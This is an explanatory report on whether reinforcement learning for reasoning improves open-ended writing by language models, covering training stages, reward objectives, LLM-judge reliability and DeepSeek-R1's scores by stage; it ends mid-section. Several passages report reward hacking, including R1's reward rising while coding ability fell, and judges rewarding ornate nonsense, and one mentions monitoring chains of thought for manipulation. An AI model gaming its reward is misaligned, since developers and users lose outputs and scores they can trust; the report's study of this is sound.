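# Does reinforcement learning for reasoning improve open-ended writing by language models?

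## What is reasoning training, and what counts as open-ended generation?

Reasoning training teaches a language model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. A developer gives the model many problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, checks each answer with a program, and adjusts the model to make the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the method famous in late 2024 and early 2025, and the rest of the industry soon adopted it. The text the model writes before its response is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A thinking-first model ("thinking model" for short) is trained to write a trace first. Some models let users switch between a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode.

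People also ask these models for stories, essays, advice and chat, where no program can check the result. If a developer rewards a model for solving mathematics problems, its short stories could get better, get worse or stay much the same. They could get better because plotting a story, like solving a hard problem, takes planning and going back over earlier steps. They could get worse because millions of rewards for reaching the one right answer may teach the model habits that suit stories badly. Or they could stay much the same because the two skills may have little to do with each other.

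*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these training methods, prints two responses to a request for a short poem about a goldfish. DeepSeek-V3 writes two rhyming stanzas without a reasoning trace. DeepSeek-R1 first writes several paragraphs of notes, which include possible images (a gilded bowl, a crystal globe), verbs for swimming, a theme, a rhyme scheme and a reminder to avoid clichés. It then writes a longer and more ornate poem. The notes may not explain the difference, because the two models also went through different training, any part of which could have changed the poem.

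### The stages of training

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 is a useful example because the data and intermediate models from every stage are public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The later batch included some reasoning traces, so even a "base" model, the product of these early stages, may have been trained on such traces before reasoning training begins.

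A base model continues text, so given a question about the capital of France, it may well produce more questions about capitals instead of answering. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to respond by training it to imitate example responses to prompts. For a thinking model, the examples include reasoning traces. Developers often take the examples from another, usually stronger, model, and this form of SFT is called distillation.

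Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and shifts the model's probabilities towards the better one. Reinforcement learning then has the model write its own responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, ran the stages in this order and gave the last one, which automatically checks for correct answers, its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). By Lambert's count, Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs, but only some ten thousand prompts for RLVR.

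DeepSeek relied far more on reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT, using problems with checkable answers. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and its narrow training left it limited in areas such as writing. R1's training had four stages: a little SFT on conversational traces, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, a much larger round of SFT that included writing, and a final round of reinforcement learning. The final round checked correctness throughout, but rewarded responses that people would like only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. A good story from R1 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of mathematics training, because the model was also trained on writing and rewarded for pleasing responses.

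The labels can also mislead. Ettinger and colleagues describe the last stage of training for Olmo 3's thinking model as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but its prompts include general chat, where no rule can verify the responses.

### Three objectives

The effect of reinforcement learning depends on what earns the reward. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) describes three versions of reinforcement learning in a common notation, where x is the prompt, z is the reasoning trace and y is the response. A function r(x, y) scores how well people are likely to receive the response.

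| Method | What the model writes | What training maximises, on average |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback | y | r(x, y) |
| RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | z, then y | 1 if y matches the known answer, otherwise 0 |
| RLMT, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking | z, then y | r(x, y) |

The average runs over the prompts in the training set and over the responses the model might write to each.

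In RLHF the score r(x, y) comes from a reward model, a second language model that predicts human preference. In the usual method, which Raschka describes in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, people rank several responses to the same prompt. Developers then take a copy of the fine-tuned model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train it until its numbers agree with the rankings. A model can also make the comparisons in place of people. For R1's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

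RLVR needs no such model. In Lambert's example, the language model must add all the prime numbers below 20. It puts its final answer in a marked box, a short script extracts the answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer is 77. For code, a checker runs the program on inputs with known outputs.

Bhaskar and colleagues proposed RLMT, which combines the trace from RLVR with the reward from RLHF. In the table, RLMT therefore differs from RLHF only in having the model think first, and from RLVR only in the reward. None of the three methods scores the quality of the trace, although developers add small rewards for its form. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for placing its trace between the right tags, and R1 for keeping the trace in one language.

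### One training step, worked through

A training algorithm then uses the reward to update the model. A common one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same prompt.

Take one mathematics problem and let the model write four complete attempts, each with its own trace and answer. The checker finds that the first and last are correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. GRPO now computes an advantage for each attempt, the number that sets how far training will push that attempt up or down:

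advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the four advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. (As *OR Else* (2026) points out, the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the squared differences by three instead of four would give about ±0.87, with the same signs.)

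Training then raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the two wrong ones, including the tokens in the traces. The checker does not evaluate the traces, but those that tend to come before right answers still become more common. A limit on how far a single update can move the probabilities and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model keep the change small. The effect comes from repetition, with R1-Zero making 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step for 10,400 steps, or more than five million attempts.

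An attempt's advantage also depends on how the rest of its group scores. If only one of the four answers is right, the mean falls to 0.25, and the correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 against −0.58 for each of the others, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

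The same arithmetic applies outside mathematics. Suppose the prompt asks for a story and a reward model gives four attempts the scores 7, 5, 5 and 3. The mean is 5, the standard deviation is about 1.41, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO will reinforce the top-scoring story just as it would a correct proof, but it is difficult to know whether the story deserved to be reinforced.

### Requests without an answer key

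Open-ended generation means producing text for a request that has many acceptable responses and no answer key. Fiction is the obvious case, but the category is much wider. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, started from 37,426 short English requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. They had GPT-4o sort them by whether a request allows one valid response or several, and ended up with 26,070 open-ended requests and 8,817 closed ones. Creative content made up 58% of the open-ended set. Explanations of concepts and help with learning a skill each accounted for nearly 24%, and brainstorming for 15%. (A request could fall into more than one category.)

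An open-ended task can still have wrong answers. Lambert contrasts the prime-number problem with a request to explain opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative one gives up. Many different explanations can be correct, and to compare them a scorer has to weigh clarity, completeness and helpfulness, which a script cannot judge by looking up an answer.

A story has no correct answer to check against. If it were matched against a known good story, as RLVR matches a number, almost every other good story would score zero. A program can check some surface features, such as the word count or whether a required phrase appears, and Lambert and colleagues included precise instructions of this sort among their verifiable tasks. But a dull story of exactly 500 words passes a word-count check as easily as a good one. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which is about training models to tell stories,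 attributes the difficulty of designing rewards to this missing ground truth. *R2-Write* (2026) also separates tasks that have a ground truth from those that don't, and groups long research reports with fiction in the second category, even when the user supplies the source material.

That leaves the reward model, which predicts what readers will like. Reinforcement learning is very good at finding text that raises the score, even when the text is no better. Researchers call this failure reward hacking. DeepSeek cited this risk when it chose not to use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks.

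### What it would mean for writing to improve

"Better" can refer to at least four different outcomes, and studies of the subject rarely measure all of them.

Quality here means how good readers judge a text to be. A study can ask them to rate one text at a time or to choose between two. Readers disagree in both cases, so Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent judgements on each item, and their annotators often split over which of two responses was better. An average score of 3 out of 5 may mean that every reader found a story passable, or that half loved it and half disliked it. Because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, many studies instead use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts.

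Instruction following is a narrower outcome. It means the text does what the request specified, such as keeping to 300 words, writing in the second person or not mentioning rain. A program can check many of these requirements, so this outcome is the closest to what RLVR already rewards.

Output diversity is how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ from one another. Jiang and colleagues measured it by drawing 50 responses to each prompt, converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaging the similarity over all pairs. This average is hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Two poems about the sea resemble each other more than either resembles an advertisement for a phone case, regardless of who wrote them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that responses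 to unrelated prompts are too easy a baseline. Comparing two models, or two stages of one model, on identical prompts avoids this problem.

Style is a text's tone, sentence rhythms, and recurring words and images. Lambert separates it from format, the arrangement of a text into headings, lists and paragraphs. For example, a reply to someone panicking about a presentation can be brisk or warm in style while recommending the same practice run. Advice about sleep can be formatted as one sentence or as a page of bullet points. Differences in style or format are not in themselves differences in quality, but readers and reward models may respond to them.

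A model can improve on one of these outcomes and get worse on another. If it gave fifty people the same excellent story, it would score very high on quality and zero on diversity. That repetition would bother a magazine editor who received all fifty submissions, even if each person was delighted with the story. A model might also learn to write richer stories that exceed the word limit, or to stay within every limit but write flat prose.

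### Four questions in one

The question of whether reasoning training improves writing contains four separate questions:

1. What does RLVR do to a model's writing, when all the rewards come from problems with checkable answers?
2. What do rewards for open-ended responses do, whether or not the model thinks first?
3. What does thinking at the time of writing do, if the model itself stays the same and only the trace comes or goes?
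4. How much of any improvement comes from a generally more capable model, with more knowledge and a better grasp of what the user asked for?

Ordinary comparisons don't separate these factors. R1 and V3, which wrote the two goldfish poems, differ on the first three, so the poems alone can't show how much each factor contributed. Whether a model writes a trace is also a poor guide to how it was trained. DeepSeek trained a set of smaller models to imitate R1's output, and these write long traces even though DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning to teach them to reason. Conversely, Olmo 3's Instruct model responds without a trace, but according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), its fine-tuning began from a model that had already learned to think first. The same study also runs Olmo's thinking models with an empty trace inserted, so that they have to respond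 immediately. Any remaining difference from the base model must then come from the trained weights.

General capability is the hardest of the four to control for. A developer who releases a new thinking model has usually also changed the pre-training data, the model size and the fine-tuning examples, and any of these changes could improve the model's short stories even without training on mathematics problems.

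## Can automatic judges tell whether thinking models write better?

Most comparisons of writing by thinking models and other models rely on LLM judges. The value of these comparisons depends on how the judges produce their scores and how often people would agree with those scores.

### How the writing benchmarks score

A writing benchmark consists of a fixed set of prompts, a judge, and a rule for turning the judge's verdicts into a number.

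EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 has each model respond to 32 prompts three times, producing 96 pieces of writing. The prompts ask for things that language models tend to do badly, such as humour, romance, unusual narrators and keeping track of where characters are. A Claude model grades each piece against a list of criteria. It then compares pieces by models with similar grades, and the benchmark converts the wins and losses, weighted by margin, into Elo ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. EQ-Bench's separate test of emotional intelligence also bases its ratings on pairwise comparisons by an LLM judge.

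*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) scores each response on its own. Most of its 1,239 requests are for working documents in fields such as finance, law and education, and only 242 fall under literature and art. A language model writes five criteria for each request, a judge scores the response from 1 to 10 on each, and the final score is the average. To save money, Wu and colleagues trained a small model with 7 billion parameters to do the judging. Its input is limited to 2,048 tokens, and the requests alone average 1,546, so a long response often won't fit.

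Thinking models did not consistently score higher than ordinary ones on this benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.55 against 7.95 for DeepSeek-V3, but OpenAI's o1-preview, also a thinking model, scored 8.15 against 8.16 for the ordinary ChatGPT-4o. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 7.43 to 8.49, almost level with R1, after fine-tuning on 12,000 writing examples. That small model may have learned to write about as well as R1, but it seems more likely that it learned to produce the kind of text that scores well.

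WildBench uses difficult requests that people sent to chatbots. Its judge uses a checklist made for each request to either score a response or compare it with one from a baseline model. In the comparisons, a narrow win can count as a tie if the winning response is much longer.

### Sixty pairs of stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared an LLM judge with seven human readers on the same stories. It used the Psychological Depth Scale, which covers authenticity, empathy, engagement, narrative complexity, and how strongly a story provokes emotion.

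The researchers built the judge with some care. They started from 97 stories that people had already rated on the scale, and tried several versions of Llama and Qwen models with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. No version was best at everything, so they used the best one for each quality. The resulting ensemble's scores had a correlation of 0.646 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the stories in exactly the same order. An earlier judge for the same scale had managed about 0.51. (The researchers chose the versions and calculated the correlation on the same stories, so 0.646 is probably a little flattering.)

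They then collected 20 story premises, 15 from a Reddit forum for writing prompts and five from the writing site Reedsy. For each premise they made three pairs of stories: GPT-5 against GPT-4o with GPT-5's reasoning effort on automatic, the same two models with GPT-5's effort on high, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. That gave 60 pairs, with a target length of 400 to 600 words per story. The seven readers were undergraduates in English and psychology who did not know which model had written each story. For every pair they chose the better story on each of the five qualities and then overall, with no ties allowed, for a total of 2,520 judgments.

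The judge scored each story separately, from 1 to 5 on each quality. The story with the higher average in each pair counted as the judge's choice.

| Pair | Readers' overall votes for the thinking model | 95% interval | Pairs in which the judge chose the thinking model | Average lead in the judge's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic) against GPT-4o | 84 of 140 (60.0%) | 52.6–69.5% | 20 of 20 | 0.52 |
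| GPT-5 (high) against GPT-4o | 88 of 140 (62.9%) | 55.9–72.7% | 20 of 20 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 60 of 140 (42.9%) | 33.7–50.9% | 19 of 20 | 0.21 |

The judge therefore chose the thinking model in 59 of 60 pairs, while the readers gave it 55.2% of their votes. They liked GPT-5 somewhat better than GPT-4o but, if anything, liked R1 less than V3.

An accurate judge can produce a near-unanimous count. If 60% of readers preferred GPT-5's story in every pair, a perfect judge of majority taste would choose GPT-5 every time, and the count wouldn't show how close each pair was. So for the GPT pairs, the judge may have been right about which model readers prefer and only made a modest preference look overwhelming. Elo ratings based on its choices would exaggerate the preference too. Winning 59 comparisons out of 60 corresponds to a lead of about 700 points, while winning 55.2%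 of them corresponds to a lead of about 36.

The judge's disagreement with readers is harder to excuse on the DeepSeek pairs. The judge's choice was an average over five qualities, whereas readers answered a separate question about the story as a whole. Readers found R1's stories more emotional (61.4%) and more complex (58.6%) but less engaging (39.3%). Averaged over all five qualities, R1 got 52% of their votes, so readers were about evenly split by the judge's measure. The judge, however, chose R1 almost as often as it had chosen GPT-5.

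### When readers disagree with each other

The readers also disagreed among themselves. Individual readers' overall votes for the thinking models ranged from 36.7% to 80.0%. The study summarises this with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Any two readers gave the same answer 53.8% of the time and disagreed 46.2% of the time. Two people tossing coins would disagree about 50% of the time, so alpha is roughly 1 − 46.2/50, or 0.08. The study's exact figure, averaged over the six questions, is 0.070. On the older stories, with the same scale, alpha had been about 0.72.

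One explanation is that the older set included human writing and the output of much weaker models, and nearly everyone can tell a good story from a bad one. The new pairs were much closer in quality. Checks found little evidence of careless reading, another possible explanation. Readers' median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, they kept a steady pace, and no single reader moved the overall result by more than four percentage points. The readers also seem to have wanted different things. Two put most weight on engagement and authenticity, while others gave some weight to everything. Seven people are too few to sort readers into types, but their differences make it doubtful that there is a single human preference for a judge to predict.

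The study has other limits. It kept one story from each model for each premise, so an unusually good or bad story could decide a pair. The researchers could generate a story up to ten times to get the length right, and did not record how often each model needed this. All seven readers came from one university, and some of their choices may have been guesses because they could not declare a tie. The study is also better evidence about judges than about thinking models, because it does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and even R1, which DeepSeek built from V3's base model, went through further training on writing.

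### Why the judge may have favoured the thinking models

Three well-known biases of LLM judges can't easily explain the result. Judges can favour whichever of two texts comes first (or second), but this judge scored one story at a time. They can favour longer texts, but all the stories were about the same length. They can also favour their own writing, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports this bias even when judges work from detailed criteria. The bias extends to writing by models from the same family, but no Llama or Qwen model wrote any of the stories in the 60 pairs.

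(Self-preference is also easy to overstate. A judge may pick its own wrong answer to a question simply because it can't do the question, and it might pick the same wrong answer from any other model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* corrects for this by comparing how a judge votes on its own responses with how it votes on another model's, and finds that the confusion explains part of the effect in earlier research.)

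That leaves style. The thinking models wrote shorter sentences, and stories with shorter sentences tended to get higher engagement scores from the judge (the correlation with average sentence length was −0.70). The scores also fell slightly as lexical variety rose. The study measured variety as the share of distinct words within a window moved along the text. The thinking models averaged 0.896 on this measure and the others 0.907, a very small difference.

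Readers, like the judge, tended to favour the story with shorter sentences, and more so when the difference in sentence length was larger (r = −0.59). So the judge was not necessarily fooled by short sentences, which may have made those stories better or gone along with something else that did. In the DeepSeek pairs, sentence length hardly differed, yet the judge still chose R1 in 19 out of 20. Something else must have raised R1's scores, perhaps its imagery or other habits of phrasing that the study did not measure.

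Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, has tested more directly whether literary-sounding language by itself can raise a judge's scores. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes his method. He started with a plain text about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate the literary quality out of ten. Some of the extreme versions were close to gibberish, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", but the models still rated them highly, even with reasoning turned on.

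Heilig's texts are only a few sentences long and he wrote them to find a weakness, so they don't show how often a judge would go wrong on ordinary stories. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge who was not involved, also doubted that people are so different from the models. Still, the models Heilig tested are the same kinds that researchers use as judges and developers use to produce training data. If a judge rewards ornate writing, a model trained with that judge will learn to write that way.

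### How often judges and reward models match people's choices

A more general way to test a judge is to give it pairs of texts for which people have already chosen the better one and count how often it agrees with them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a demanding version called WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, from poetry and fiction to speeches and product reviews. They removed texts with serious grammatical mistakes, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators scored the remaining texts, and a pair stayed in only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better. The texts in each remaining pair should therefore differ mostly in creativity, style and feeling. Chen, Dong and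 colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, later tested newer judges on 526 of these pairs, showing each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for position.

Two other tests use only stories. *LitBench* takes its 2,480 test pairs from Reddit. In *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the judge must pick the best of four stories, so guessing is right only 25% of the time.

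| Test | Guessing | General reward models | LLM judges | Reward models trained on stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | 50% | 52.7% on average | 53.9% on average | not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | 50% | not tested | 51–64% | not tested |
| *LitBench* | 50% | not given | 73% for the best | 78% |
| Xia and colleagues | 25% | 15–50% | 66.3% for the best | 61–75% |

(The figures for general reward models cover the standard kind, which outputs a score without writing anything first.)

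LLM judges do poorly on WritingPreferenceBench. The best, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7% on the English pairs, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. Newer models aren't clearly better, since GPT-5.2 scored 52.7% in the later test. When Chen and colleagues gave the judges explicit criteria, GPT-5.2 rose to 57.2%, but most of the others didn't improve.

The results for individual models and genres deserve less weight than the averages. One of the four standard reward models that Ying and colleagues tested was built for mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge poetry well. Its English results are also identical to another model's in seven out of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The large swings between genres may reflect small samples. On Chinese poetry, for example, one model scored 18.2% and another 81.8%, the percentages that two and nine right answers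 out of eleven would give. If the category is that small, a handful of poems accounts for the difference.

It is unclear whether reasoning before scoring makes a judge more accurate. Ying and colleagues report 81.8% accuracy for reward models that write out their reasoning first, but that figure is for the best of three models, on English only. The average across all three models and both languages is about 65%, and one model got 50.3% on Chinese. Among ordinary LLM judges, they found almost no relation between reasoning ability and accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested the same Qwen model with and without thinking. It got 63.9% with thinking and 61.6% without, a gap that could easily be chance in a sample of 526.

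Training judges on stories seems to help more. The reward model in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained specifically on stories, matched expert annotators 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a standard reward model. Xia and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 100,000 pairs of stories, and its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 75.0%.

The higher scores in the table partly reflect tests that are easier or that favor language-model judges. *LitBench* measures preference by Reddit votes, and Ying and colleagues object that these also depend on popularity and timing. Xia and colleagues had four language models vote on the best story. People then checked the result, starting from scratch only where the models strongly disagreed. This favors judges that agree with other language models. Even so, several standard reward models did worse than guessing, and Xia and colleagues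 found that existing reward models tend to score stories by language models higher than stories by people. This is a serious problem for RLHF and RLMT, which depend on reward models.

A judge can also score low because readers disagree about which text is better. The seven readers of the GPT and DeepSeek stories agreed with each other only 53.8% of the time, so a judge as good as another reader would have looked almost useless on those pairs. The pairs in WritingPreferenceBench should be easier, because annotators had to agree on them, but we can't tell how far a score of 53.9% falls below human performance without knowing how often a new reader would match the labels.

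Agreement is weak for single scores too. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an LLM's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 qualities, using a measure that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement was above 0.30 only for elaboration, roughly how developed a story is. For surprise it was 0.01, so the LLM's ratings were almost unrelated to people's.

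### The case for using them anyway

The most obvious advantage of LLM judges is their low cost. Each reader in the study of psychological depth earned $100 for working through 60 pairs in a week. An LLM judge can do the same work in minutes and repeat it for every intermediate version of a model. Without such judges, many of the experiments on reasoning training and writing would not exist.

Automatic judges also agree with one another. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five judges scored 950 short creative responses with an alpha of 0.586 for quality and 0.654 for novelty. That is far above the seven readers' 0.070, although the texts were different and may have been easier to tell apart. Consistency makes small differences between two models easier to detect, but judges can agree and still be wrong. All five judge versions in the psychological depth study favoured the thinking models,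 by between 77.5% and 96.3%, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed an error. Three of the five were the same Llama model with different prompts.

Automatic judges agree with people in many settings. Wu and colleagues checked WritingBench against five human annotators on 300 requests and found 79% to 87% agreement, depending on the judge. Agreement fell to 65–69% when the judges used one fixed list of criteria instead of criteria written for each request. Many of these requests have definite requirements, such as a format to follow or source material to use, and it is easier to agree on whether a report includes the right figures than on whether a story is moving. *Correct Looks Better* found that judges also do well when there is a right answer. It turned five well-known benchmarks into free-form questions and ranked models by an LLM judge's pairwise choices. This ranking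 had a correlation above 0.9 with the models' ranking by accuracy.

*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) found an intermediate level of agreement between automatic judges and a human. It used three automatic judges to rate analogies and blends of ideas. One of its authors rated 60 of the items without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with the majority 66% of the time, and 75% of the time when the three judges were unanimous. So a unanimous verdict from different judges is more likely to match a human's, at least for short pieces and one human rater.

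Some researchers argue that an automatic judge need only do as well as a person. *CreativityPrism* (2025) applies a test of this kind, which leaves out one annotator and checks whether the judge comes closer to the remaining annotators than the omitted one does, within a margin of error. Its judges passed. This is a fair standard for replacing a rater, but it gets easier to meet as people disagree more, which is when careful judging is especially important.

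Human votes are also an imperfect measure. Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in careful human evaluation, complains that visitors to public leaderboards vote after a few seconds and reward confident, polished prose. In one story it cites, a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. An automatic judge might catch this inconsistency, which a hurried reader will miss.

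### How much weight to give a judge's verdict

Averaging over more stories reduces a judge's random errors but not a consistent bias toward one model's style. If that bias produces the wrong result, a larger test will make the result look more certain. This is a particular risk when comparing thinking and non-thinking models, because their styles may differ in the same way on every prompt.

When a judge prefers one good model to another, the safest conclusion is therefore that the writing has changed in a way the judge rewards. Calling the change an improvement requires people to have compared the same kind of texts, ideally blind, as the seven readers did, or at least a human check alongside the automatic one, like the one Bhaskar and colleagues ran for RLMT. A judge is more trustworthy for detecting that a model has become incoherent or stopped following instructions, because people and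 judges mostly agree about large failures, and less trustworthy when it resembles the reward model that trained the winner. A 90% win rate means that the judge was consistent, which can happen even if readers would barely notice the difference.

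## Does training on mathematics and code alone improve writing?

Before introducing o1 in September 2024, OpenAI asked human trainers to compare anonymised responses from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1, to difficult, open-ended prompts. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the evaluators preferred GPT-4o for personal writing.

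DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and readers disagreed about its fiction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected early reactions in *On DeepSeek's r1*. One user put R1 in the top 5% of writers, or the top 1% with a good prompt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, found its fiction unreadable. Another reader thought it sounded like a first-year student trying too hard, but was still far better than any other model's fiction. Mowshowitz called the stories slop and noted that o1's creative writing had not been impressive either.

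The praise for R1 is weaker evidence than OpenAI's test, in which the trainers did not know which model had written each response. R1's early users knew which model they were using, picked their own examples, and could read the reasoning trace, which several of them enjoyed. When seven readers later compared stories blind, they liked R1's slightly less than V3's, if anything.

Neither case shows the effect of training on mathematics and code alone. OpenAI's post describes o1's training only in outline, and R1 also learned from examples of writing and from preference rewards. But DeepSeek published scores for the models it saved between training stages, which help show where R1's gains came from.

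### R1's scores, stage by stage

Two of the tests in *DeepSeek-R1*, AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, measure how well a model handles general requests. In both, an LLM judge (here GPT-4 Turbo) compares the model's response with a reference response, and a higher score means more wins. AlpacaEval 2.0 also corrects for length. DeepSeek gave the judge only the final responses, without the reasoning traces. The table includes AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, to show how reasoning changed at the same time. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are DeepSeek's names for the intermediate models.

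| Model | Latest stage of training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model, checkable problems only | 24.7 | 53.6 | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | SFT of the base model on a few thousand readable traces | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | SFT of the base model on 800,000 examples, some of them writing | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
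| R1 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with preference rewards near the end | 87.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 |
| V3, for comparison | Ordinary training of the same base model | 70.0 | 85.5 | 39.2 |

R1-Zero had the most reinforcement learning on checkable problems and the worst chat scores. DeepSeek's table has no scores for the base model, which may have been even worse, so it doesn't show whether the training harmed R1-Zero's chat.

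The AlpacaEval score doubled at Dev1, even though performance in mathematics fell. DeepSeek made the training examples for this stage from R1-Zero's correct solutions. People rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style, and DeepSeek prompted a language model to rewrite more in the same style. It also replaced R1-Zero's bare final answers with short, readable solutions. Much of the gain may therefore come from presentation. The judge never saw the traces, so if R1-Zero answered general requests as tersely as mathematics problems, the judge had very little text to evaluate.

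The comparison of Dev1 with Dev2 comes closest to answering this question. DeepSeek produced Dev2 by training Dev1 further on mathematics, code, science and logic problems, with rewards for correct answers and for keeping the reasoning trace in one language. The AIME score rose by 15 points. On the two chat tests, the AlpacaEval score rose by 5.7 points and the ArenaHard score fell by 3.8. Scores for following precise instructions barely changed (71.7% to 72.0%). DeepSeek concluded that this kind of training had a limited effect on tests of user preference.

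To make Dev3, DeepSeek went back to the base model instead of continuing from Dev2. It fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 reasoning examples, most of them written by Dev2, and about 200,000 others, which included writing, role-play, translation and factual questions. The first round of reinforcement learning therefore influenced the final R1 only through the examples Dev2 wrote. Chat scores rose a little again, but Dev3 still scored below V3, the ordinary model made from the same base, on both tests.

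R1 moved ahead only in the last stage of training, which added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard, but just 1.7 on AIME. DeepSeek introduced preference rewards only near the end of this stage and reports no score from just before then, so the stage's earlier steps could have contributed. But the preference rewards are the more likely cause, because the earlier round of training on checkable problems had changed the AlpacaEval and ArenaHard scores only slightly.

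It is less certain how much of that last gain readers would notice. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on comparisons that V3 made using ArenaHard's judging prompt, which asks for helpful, relevant and concise responses and, where appropriate, creative ones. So the final stage rewarded R1 for something very close to what ArenaHard measures. DeepSeek also found that longer training on this reward led to reward hacking, in which the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

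On 24 January 2025, the finished R1 model tied for first place with o1 and one of Google's Gemini models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous responses. The ranking was statistically adjusted for style. It covers all kinds of requests and includes only the finished version of R1, so it cannot show which training stage users were responding to.

### Three explanations of R1's fiction

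Online discussions produced several theories about why R1's stories stood out. DeepSeek's description of the training makes it possible to check three of them.

One theory is that R1 had lighter guardrails than its American rivals. Mowshowitz quotes a user who praised it for speaking freely without "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. DeepSeek's safety test, with 1,120 questions about topics such as crime, discrimination and self-harm, partly supports the theory. Without an external filter, R1 refused 5.6% of the questions, compared with 8.1% for V3, 17.1% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for o1. R1 also gave unsafe answers more often than any of these models.

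A model that rarely refuses will be more willing to write a violent or disturbing story, and o1 may have lost some users by refusing such requests. But low refusal rates don't explain much about the prose. V3 refused nearly as rarely as R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused even less often (3.6%). DeepSeek also trained R1 for safety, using rewards in the last stage from a safety model trained on 106,000 labelled examples.

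According to another theory, DeepSeek applied preference rewards to the reasoning as well as the response, so R1 learned to think in an appealing way. OpenAI had ruled this out for o1, arguing that it could not train user preferences into the chain of thought if it wanted to monitor that reasoning for signs of manipulation.

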